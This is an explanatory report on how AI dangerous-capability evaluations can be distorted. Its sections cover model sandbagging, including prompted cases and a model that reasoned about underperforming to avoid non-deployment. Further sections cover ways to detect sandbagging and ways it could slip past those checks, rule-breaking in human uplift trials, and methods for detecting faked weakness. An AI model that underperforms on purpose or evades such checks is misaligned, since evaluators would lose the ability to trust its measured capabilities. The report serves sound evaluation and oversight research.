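Models can sandbag when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that models could score low on dangerous subjects while maintaining their general performance. An evaluator who looked only for a general drop in ability would miss this. The experiment is good evidence that a dishonest developer could lower a model's score, but it doesn't show that a model would do so unprompted.

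In another experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers instead gave the model a motive to underperform. They told it that its goal was to advance mathematics and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to the behaviour evaluators worry about, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

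*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that models in such experiments do more than follow instructions, because 99.3% of the sandbagging samples contained reasoning about self-preservation. But the prompts set a score to stay under, and at least one threatened to remove the model's abilities, so the models may have been repeating a motive they had just read. The paper also found that GPT-4o-mini often said it would do badly on a general knowledge test and then did not, with a gap of 78% between intention and result. It treats this as further evidence against simple obedience, though the model could also have been trying to obey and been bad at failing on purpose.

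*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions, so a check for below-chance scores didn't catch them.

### Low scores that nobody asked for

There is much less evidence of sandbagging without such prompts. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to a January 2026 summary of its report by the law firm CMS (*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026)). *Overview* lists one apparent case of sandbagging by the later Claude Mythos Preview, so AISI's finding may not hold for newer models.

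Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a borderline case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted correct answers instead, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have noticed nothing unusual.

Ordinary faults are a much better documented cause of low scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and faults in the models' use of tools. A developer can also accidentally train a model to underperform. For example, training meant to erase dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may lead it to give poor answers without saying so, instead of refusing openly.

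Anthropic looked for deliberate and accidental underperformance in Claude Opus 4.6. Another model graded 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous capability evaluations, and a researcher read every one that the grader flagged as suspicious. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader caught every case, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. But the grader relied mostly on what Opus 4.6 wrote, so it could miss underperformance that the model didn't write about.

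Anthropic therefore also compared versions of the model from different stages of training. An ability that appears and then fades could be a sign that the model has begun to hide it. Out of about 200 tasks, eight showed a clear drop:

| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later versions refused more often, and a version without safeguards still scored highly |
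| 2 on AI research | Scores were near the maximum, and the tasks were easy to game |
| 1 on cyberattacks | A quirk that didn't affect success when the model had more room to work |
| 2 more on weapons | No clear explanation, but probably harmless variation |

This comparison separates refusals from other causes well because Anthropic could run the version without safeguards on the same task. The last two tasks, which Anthropic investigated only superficially, show the comparison's limits. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily escape this kind of check. A model that underperformed from the beginning would show no drop in performance.

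### How well detection works

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether investigators could detect models that deliberately underperform. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. These two had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, to show that they still had the ability. The other three did not deliberately underperform, but the red team could give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

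A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to determine which of five models were sandbagging. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one model correctly. Calling every model honest would have been right for three. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

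| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying the prompts | Many false alarms, and a missed sandbagger |
| Probes for deception | Correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but harmless oddities also set them off |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | Ineffective |

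These results can't give a general detection rate, because they come from one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same open model. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out its own strategy might be easier to catch. Newer research doesn't show probes to be much more dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work from 2026 in which probes' performance varied from model to model and generalized poorly across types of deception.

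The training result is useful for more than detecting sandbagging. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a copy trained on one correct answer scores 52%. The training may have revealed a hidden ability, or the example may have shown the copy what kind of answer the test requires. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model was sandbagging has to find out which. But if extra safeguards apply at 45%, the developer should adopt them either way, because the model needed only one example to reach 52%.

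Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. They also used questions with clear right answers, whereas many dangerous capability evaluations use open-ended tasks. If the model is closed, its developer usually has to do the training, so the evaluator has to give the developer at least one item and a correct answer. The evaluator should use a spare item for this and leave it out of the score.

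## Human subjects who break the rules of an uplift trial

In an uplift trial, a student in the control arm who has repeatedly failed a laboratory step may secretly ask a chatbot for help. Secret AI use makes the system under test look safer than it is, and several other kinds of rule-breaking can have the same effect.

### How volunteers spoil the comparison

Secret AI use by the control arm is the most obvious threat, and studies of online work suggest that it is common. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on a crowdwork site had used a language model to summarize a text. In a later study they put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them less convenient to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

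*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Argentina that more closely resembles an uplift trial. The researchers gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. About 13% of the control arm seem to have used AI anyway. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in word count. Participants worked on personal computers and could earn about $18 in gift cards for a good answer, so they had the opportunity and a motive to cheat. The word-count method can wrongly flag someone who drafts an honest answer in another program and pastes it in, and it can miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

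Help can also come from people. A friend with a biology degree may explain what went wrong. Even if both arms get equal amounts of this help, it can shrink the gap between them, because a volunteer with a good tutor has less need of AI. Volunteers in the AI arm can also pass on the model's instructions to the other arm and still have them, unlike patients in a drug trial, who have fewer pills left after sharing. Talk within one arm is a problem too, because friends who share a trick tend to succeed or fail together, so their results provide less evidence than those of the same number of strangers.

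Study at home is harder to notice. Because of it, a trial meant to measure what novices can learn in 150 hours may instead measure what they can learn in 250. If controls study more to make up for not having AI, the gap between the groups shrinks again.

Dropouts can bias the measured effect of AI in either direction. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 40 would succeed with AI and 20 without it. If 20 discouraged controls leave, all of whom would have failed, the success rate among the remaining controls is 25% and the gap between the arms shrinks from 20 points to 15. Counting the dropouts as failures restores the correct gap. But if half of them would have succeeded, counting them all as failures lowers the control arm's success rate to 10% and widens the gap to 30 points. A careful analyst therefore reports the result both with dropouts excluded and with dropouts counted as failures.

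### What clinical trials have measured

Medical researchers guard against similar problems with concealed allocation, so that whoever enrols the next patient can't find out which group that patient will join. Without it, a doctor could save the healthier patients for the new treatment. In 1995 Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials and found that those with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit of treatment, measured as an odds ratio, by about 41%. A 2012 analysis of nearly 2,000 trials found an average exaggeration of only 7% where concealment was inadequate or unclear, so the earlier figure was probably too high. In an uplift trial without concealment, an organizer who wanted a reassuring result could steer the most capable applicants into the control arm.

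In a blinded assessment, the person judging an outcome doesn't know which group the patient was in. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same kind of outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

Some people lie to get into trials. In 2013 Eric Devine and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had taken part in several studies. Three quarters had at some point hidden information that might have excluded them, and 14% had pretended to have a medical condition. Others enrol twice. When research sites in southern California pooled their records, nearly 8% of the first 1,132 people were duplicates.

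The easiest lie in a trial of novices is to hide laboratory experience. AI often helps less skilled people most. In the Argentine experiment, it raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. Experienced people who pose as novices would therefore probably reduce the measured uplift. Someone who enrolled twice might also end up in both arms and carry advice from one to the other. Checking identity documents in person makes double enrollment difficult, but an online study cannot do this.

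In AIDS drug trials of the 1980s, some patients took their capsules to chemists to find out whether they had the placebo, and some shared the real drug. Patients now compare side effects on forums and in social media groups to work out which group they are in, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many do. Volunteers in an uplift trial already know their group, so the main danger is that they will pass on the AI's advice.

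The closest medical equivalent of a control participant who uses AI is a control patient who gets the treatment elsewhere. In a large American trial of prostate cancer screening, about half of the control group had the blood test anyway in the sixth year. The trial found no reduction in deaths from prostate cancer, whereas a European trial published at the same time found a reduction of about a fifth. The two trials differed in other ways, but testing in the American control group probably explains part of the difference in results.

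### How much of the gap disappears

The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the success rate with AI, *b* the rate without it, and *c* the share of controls who secretly use it. If those controls benefit as much as the AI arm does, the control arm's measured success rate is (1 − *c*)*b* + *ca*. The measured gap is then

*a* − [(1 − *c*)*b* + *ca*] = (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose the success rate is 40% with AI and 20% without, and a quarter of controls secretly use AI. The control arm's success rate is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 15. Dividing 15 by 0.75, the share of controls who complied, recovers the true 20-point gap.

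The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The evaluator knows how many controls used AI.** If a quarter did but only 6% admit it, the evaluator divides 15 by 0.94 and gets 16 points.
- **Secret users gain as much from AI as other people would.** If they gain only half as much, perhaps because they use a weaker model or use it only at home, the measured gap is 17.5 points. Dividing by 0.75 then gives 23.3, which is too high. Secret users may be more able than other controls without upsetting the calculation, as long as AI raises their chance of success by the same amount.
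- **Everyone in the AI arm uses the AI.** If 10% don't, the measured gap is (0.90 − 0.25) × 20 = 13 points, and the evaluator has to divide by 0.65.
- **Assignment affects results only through the use of AI.** Controls who resent missing out might give up sooner, which would widen the gap for a reason that has nothing to do with the model.

The correction also can't restore lost precision. With 75 people in each arm and a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a trial has about an 85% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 20%. If secret AI use lifts the control arm to 25%, the chance falls to about 63%. Getting back to 85% would take about 140 people in each arm.

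### The Active Site trial

The largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full.

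The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment. This gave both arms the same preparation, but it also taught the controls to use a tool they then had to avoid for eight weeks.

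The organizers supplied laptops and smartphones for use during sessions only. For the controls, they blocked known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the devices and the network. They also blocked email, messaging and chatrooms, and let participants read forums but not post on them. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and software recorded which programs and websites people used. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that safety officers watched over the participants throughout.

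Outside the laboratory, the organizers relied on rules that banned all participants from studying the tasks at home and the control group from using AI for help. Nobody could enforce these rules in the evenings or at weekends, and students from the same universities could easily have met outside the trial.

An outside statistician assigned participants to the arms. The assignment program used random numbers that NIST publishes, taken at times the organizers had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it produced a convenient split. The statistician loaded the list directly into the study database, which hid it from staff.

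Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, but almost no one else did. Each participant had a secret four-letter code for submitting samples and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for other purposes. Two coordinators, called sample couriers, knew who was in which group and collected the samples. They had no part in designing the trial, judging the samples or analysing the results. The team mixed samples from both groups into batches before testing them, so that the timing wouldn't reveal which group a sample came from.

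This blinding proved useful because the organizers changed some of the rules. After the sessions ended, they lowered the success threshold for the virus task because they had supplied too little material for the original target to be realistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. If the organizers had known which samples came from which arm, readers would have reason to suspect them of choosing these changes to get the result they wanted.

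Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. The bonus seems to have rewarded staying rather than succeeding, so it discouraged dropping out without giving controls a financial reason to cheat. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions. The other 25, 12 in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm, left early or attended less often. The main analysis kept them in their original groups and counted any task they hadn't finished as a failure.

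### A null result and its possible causes

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI arm did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls), but this gap fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep coming, and access to AI may have affected who stayed.

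The trial had low statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than the organizers expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, close to the numbers in the dilution example. With 75 people in each arm, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. At the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

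Secret AI use can shrink a real benefit but can't turn it into an apparent disadvantage, so some bad luck would also have been involved. The data are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 7-point advantage for the AI arm. Even if a quarter of controls had secretly used AI with full benefit, correcting for this by dividing by 0.75 would raise the upper limit only to about 9 points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the 22-point gap the organizers planned for. It is weak evidence against a gap of a few points, which could still mean that AI doubles a novice's chance of success.

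Bad advice from the models may explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. The original study recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for the DNA task asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift even with the same kind of volunteers and the same rules.

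### Why four admissions prove little

In a survey taken when they finished or left the trial, 65 controls said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said they had done so occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Seven gave no answer. So 4 of the 76 controls, or 5.3%, admitted using AI. If all seven who gave no answer had also used it, the rate would be 14.5%, close to the 13% in the Argentine experiment.

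Hong and colleagues removed the four and found that none of their conclusions changed. The main conclusion was almost certain not to change. Even if all four had been among the five successful controls, removing them would have left one success among 72 controls and four among the 77 people with AI, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about 20% of the time. The result for the cell task could have changed more easily. If all four had succeeded at it, removing them would have lowered the *P* value from 0.059 to about 0.03, making the difference significant. Removing people after random assignment can also bias the comparison, because those who admit to breaking a rule may differ from everyone else in honesty, persistence or skill.

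A bigger problem is that the four include only people who confessed. Participants were telling the organization that paid them whether they had broken its rules. The question was also ambiguous. Read literally, it covered any use of a chatbot during the eight weeks, and it is hard to believe that 65 of 69 people, most of them students, went through the summer of 2025 without using one. Participants probably took it to mean use for the study, but some may have decided that a quick question at home about a puzzling result didn't count.

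Such reports can be very wrong, as they were in a trial of HIV prevention drugs that enrolled 5,029 women in southern and eastern Africa. Interviews suggested about 90% adherence and counts of returned products suggested about 86%, but laboratories found the drug in only 25% to 30% of blood samples from the treatment groups.

Some behaviour can suggest that a participant used a chatbot against the rules, though no blood test can detect it. Active Site recorded when people first asked for the right materials. If a control participant searched without success for a week and then arrived on Monday with a perfect list, they might have had help over the weekend, or they might just have had a good idea. An organizer could ask such participants how they reached the answer and compare their explanation with the search history on their study laptop.

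Few organizers can afford even this much supervision. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Other ways to enforce the rules

Earlier trials were shorter and usually had fewer people. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom had GPT-4. Participants answered written questions in a single supervised session of up to five hours, so they couldn't work on them at home. Controls could be disqualified for using generative AI. Staff also confiscated the experts' phones, and a proctor watched their screens in person. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither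 difference was statistically significant. This kind of exam prevents most cheating, but it can't measure what a novice could achieve in eight weeks.

The Los Alamos pilot also relied on direct observation. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT. The researchers kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy one another, and watched them for safety. But the task took about three days, so participants could have looked things up between sessions.

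In this pilot, the most obvious outside help came from the researchers. When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance so they could try as much of the procedure as possible. Within two attempts, three of the five controls finished all the steps, compared with four of the five people with AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show much uplift, and acknowledged that their help may have contributed. Ten people were too few to show a difference reliably in any case. The pilot is more useful for showing how supervisors can affect a trial. An organizer who wants to measure what people can do alone should decide in advance when staff may step in, and record every time they do.

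Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran a larger study with computer-based tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). They gave 57 novices biology problems that could take up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds did written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 did coding tasks, each either with AI or without it. Overall, people answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and more than 17% with it.

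The study's platform logged requests to its AI models, so the researchers could tell if a control used one. They gave each test a code name to make cheating harder, and told controls to use a search setting that hides AI summaries. These measures couldn't detect a chatbot in another window or on a phone. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but argue that participants had little reason to cheat. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff working in person, and their hourly pay didn't depend on their answers. This removes the financial motive that participants had in Argentina, though someone who is bored or stuck may still want a quick answer. Hourly pay also gives people little reason to try hard.

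Some participants found questions from two public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test. For the other, where they thought few questions were affected, they asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

Having each person alternate between conditions makes differences in ability matter less, but someone who learns a method from AI on Monday can use it in a task without AI on Tuesday. Blocking websites can't prevent this carryover, which, like secret AI use, would make the measured gap too small. The study's large uplift is therefore less vulnerable to cheating by controls than Active Site's null result. If participants had secretly used AI for 13% of the work meant to be done without it, and had benefited fully, the true gap would be about 14 points instead of the measured 12.

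| Trial | How the organizers enforced the rules | How a control could still get help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | One supervised session, with phones confiscated and screens watched for the experts | Students might hide a phone |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Participants kept apart and watched in person | Expert guidance, or searches between sessions |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Supplied devices, blocked sites, separate spaces and a ban on homework | A chatbot or a friend at home |
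| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Logged AI requests, code names, hourly pay and trust | A chatbot outside the platform |

Grading is also harder to blind when the result is text. OpenAI's graders didn't know who had used GPT-4, but answers written with its help tended to be longer and more detailed. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers from people who had AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. An experienced grader could often guess from the style which group an answer came from. Active Site largely avoided this problem because its assessors tested cells and DNA.

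For trials that people join from home, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings to track what participants do, and warns that control participants in online studies are likely to use AI secretly. It also recommends removing identifying data from answers and shuffling the answers before grading. These precautions are sensible, but a screen recording won't capture AI use on a second device, and graders may still recognize a writer's style after the answers are shuffled.

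An organizer could instead try to measure the cheating. Suppose most controls work from home, but a few, chosen at random, work in a supervised room without phones. If success is 20% in the room, 25% at home and 40% in the AI arm, then about a quarter of the controls at home probably had AI's full help, since (25 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.25. This assumes that supervision itself doesn't change how well people work. The method also needs many volunteers, because even with 100 controls in the room and 400 at home, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 9 points.

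## Testers who underperform or exaggerate

Volunteers who secretly use a chatbot at least want to succeed. Others stop trying or fail on purpose, and some testers report more than they found. The effect on the result depends on who does it:

| Participant | What goes wrong | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the AI arm | Underperforms | Uplift looks too small |
| Subject in the control arm | Underperforms | Uplift looks too large |
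| Expert who sets the human baseline | Makes little effort | The model looks too strong |
| Red-teamer | Stops early or keeps a method secret | Safeguards look too strong |
| Red-teamer | Exaggerates a finding | Safeguards look too weak |

Suppose 40% of people in a trial succeed with AI and 20% succeed without it. If a tenth of the people in each arm fail on purpose, the success rates fall to 36% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. The gap shrinks to 16 points if only people in the AI arm do this, and grows to 22 if only people in the control arm do.

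Someone in the AI arm might want the model to look harmless because they own shares in its developer. More often, participants probably lose patience. Active Site's completion bonus, for example, rewarded them for staying in the study rather than for succeeding.

### Hurried experts and weak baselines

Developers often compare a model with human experts. Suppose specialists answer 60% of the questions correctly when they take a whole afternoon, but 45% when they rush to finish. A model that scores 50% is below the careful experts' score but above the rushed one. If the developer has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches expert level, using the rushed score as the baseline would trigger them too early.

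*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using ten researchers' judgments as the answer key. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate each batch of 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them in pairs, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which wrote little and couldn't search the web.

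Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments they were strongly confident about. It was 77% on the final test, for which Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. A member of the team agreed in the forum that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

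An organizer can guard against a weak baseline by having several experts attempt each task and using the best attempt. This helps if one expert makes little effort, but not if the whole group rushes. It also makes the baseline slightly too high, because the best of several attempts usually involved some luck.

Human testers' effort matters even when they solve every problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched or beat the human standard for how few actions it takes to solve puzzle-like environments. That standard is meaningful only if the human players were trying to use few actions.

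### How psychologists test for faked weakness

Malingering means deliberately faking or exaggerating symptoms to get an outside benefit. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* lists compensation, drugs, and escape from military duty or prosecution among the possible benefits. To detect malingering, psychologists use performance validity tests, which check whether a person is trying.

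Some of these tests look hard but are very easy. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 simple drawings and then have to pick each one out of a pair. Most patients with real memory problems still get nearly all of them right, so examiners usually become suspicious when someone scores below 45 on the second attempt. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* describes an experiment in which half of the participants faked memory loss and scored lower than the honest participants on both attempts at this test. They also made more errors on another test, which asked whether they had seen each item before. The difference from honest participants was larger for wrong "no" answers (2.54 standard deviations) than for wrong "yes" answers (1.38).

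*Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* describes a test that includes a hidden check of the same kind. People adjust two circles until they look the same size. Concussed and healthy people do this about equally well, so a very bad result is unlikely to come from the injury. But this doesn't show that the check catches most fakers, because a careful one may guess that anybody can match two circles.

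An uplift trial could include a few easy steps, such as filling a tube with coloured water to a marked line. A participant who fails these after a week of training is either not trying or has a difficulty staff should know about.

Consistency checks flag answers that don't fit together, such as different replies to the same question, or failures on easy items by someone who solves hard ones. The person-fit statistic lz does this for exams. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied related exam statistics to 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found that these statistics could detect naive sandbagging. A more careful sandbagger, human or AI, could miss only the hardest questions and look like an honest test-taker of lower ability.

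### Scoring below chance

In a forced-choice test, people must pick one of a fixed number of options, so even someone who knows nothing will sometimes be right. A person has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, explain that people with a genuine impairment score at about chance level, whereas fakers who avoid the right answers score below it.

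Someone who guesses on 50 two-choice questions gets 25 right on average. The chance of getting exactly *i* right is C(50, *i*)/2^50. Adding this up from *i* = 0 to *i* = 17 gives about a 1.6% chance of scoring 17 or less, so a score that low suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

The cutoff for scoring significantly below chance depends on the length of the test. At the 5% level, a person has to score at most 1 out of 10, 18 out of 50 or 41 out of 100, so a short test can detect only blatant avoidance of correct answers. For hearing tests, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend calculating the cutoff for each test length instead of using one fixed percentage.

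Even a long test does not detect moderate faking. The table shows four people who take the 50-question test. The last three know every answer and deliberately get some wrong.

| Strategy | Average score | Chance of 17 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 25 | 1.6% |
| Aims for 25% | 12.5 | 94% |
| Aims for 40% | 20 | 24% |
| Aims for 60% | 30 | Under 0.1% |

A score below chance is good evidence of faking on a test like this. But an expert who could score 90% and aims for 60% would almost certainly pass a check for below-chance scores while lowering a human baseline by 30 points, so an ordinary score is very little evidence of honesty.

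Many fakers answer at random, which also gets them past the check. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 people to fake red-green colour-blindness and used a runs test, among other methods, to look for deliberate randomness. The test counts how often a sequence switches, for example between right and wrong answers. A real guesser switches about half the time, or 24 to 25 times in 50 answers. People who try to look random tend to switch too often, and a guesser would make 33 or more switches only about 1% of the time. Software that picks answers at random would also pass this test.

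### Athletes who fake a poor baseline

Many athletes take a computerized baseline test before the season so that doctors can compare the score with one from a test taken after a blow to the head. A player who scores low on the baseline will show a smaller drop after an injury and may get back on the field sooner. One parent in *Navigating uncertainty* said that some young athletes "low ball it on purpose". Another worried that explaining how doctors use the baseline would teach players how to cheat.

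The most widely used test, ImPACT, has built-in checks for invalid results. In 2012 Kristi Erdal asked 75 college athletes who had already taken it to do worse without setting off the checks, and eight of them (11%) succeeded. In 2013 Schatz and Glatts compared people who were coached on how to fake with people who faked without coaching, and the checks caught roughly two thirds of each group. Raab and colleagues reported in 2020 that the checks missed half of the people who deliberately underperformed. Erdal's athletes had to lower their scores significantly as well as avoid detection, which may explain part of the difference.

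Coaching seems to help fakers mainly when it covers the detection methods. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reviews experiments in which healthy people faked brain injuries. Those who had learned only about common symptoms were about as easy to catch as those with no help. Those who also knew that some tests were meant to catch fakers, and had hints on avoiding detection, often passed. Most of this research looked at one test at a time, and passing several different checks is probably harder.

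An organizer of an uplift trial should therefore tell participants that it will check their effort, but not how. The checks will be hard to keep secret if the same specialists take part in many trials or the organizer publishes its full methods.

Honest people can also fail these checks. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* examines ADHD as one cause of invalid ImPACT results. Excluding everyone with an invalid result would remove some honest volunteers. If the AI makes a long task easier to concentrate on, one arm might lose more of them than the other.

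### When a model scores below chance

In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran TASTE on three newer models and posted the results as *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* The other two models scored near chance. A guesser would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, and 37 or fewer only about 4% of the time. In a human patient, a score that low would raise suspicion of faking. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses signs of sandbagging in the previous version, so the suspicion is reasonable here too, though there are several other possible explanations.

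One is luck. Baig and colleagues had already tested 19 models. If those and the three newer ones all guessed independently, there would be a 57% chance that at least one got 37 or fewer pairs right.

The pairs also overlap, because they come from only 50 proposals and a single proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Suppose a model always rejects one proposal that the researchers preferred in all ten of its pairs, and picks at random in the other 82. Its chance of getting 37 or fewer right is then 22%, compared with 4% if it picked at random in all 92.

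A more basic problem is that TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, so a model with consistent but different preferences can score below chance while trying its best. This may have happened on some pairs to Fable 5, the best model in the original study. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

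Baig and colleagues found a likely reason. When both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it, although the scoring guide said not to focus on this. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

The order of the options can matter too. Switching the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found a larger problem in their own test of aesthetic judgment. Before they randomized the sides, the better item was on the same side in about 92% of pairs, so a model that always chose the other side would have scored about 8% without recognizing any of the right answers.

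Refusals can have the same effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On a test with 50 two-choice questions, a model that refused 20 and guessed the rest would get about 15 right.

Wang's result is therefore a reason to investigate GPT-6.2 Astra, but weak evidence that it hid its ability. A good next step would be to test it on new pairs made from different proposals, in both orders and without the original questions. If it still scored well below chance, luck and the known biases would be less plausible explanations.

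### Red-teamers who exaggerate

Red-teamers often have a reason to exaggerate their findings. A bounty that pays more for severe problems rewards them for calling a vague answer a weapons recipe, and one that pays per finding rewards them for reporting 20 versions of the same trick as 20 weaknesses. Even unpaid testers may want publicity or believe that a frightening example will make a company act.

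Nobody seems to have measured how often AI red-teamers exaggerate, but software bug bounties show how many bad reports a reward can attract. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl software project, wrote that only about 5% of that year's security reports had been genuine. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Many of the bad reports seem to have come from people who pasted in unchecked AI output, so the figure is better evidence of carelessness than of fraud.

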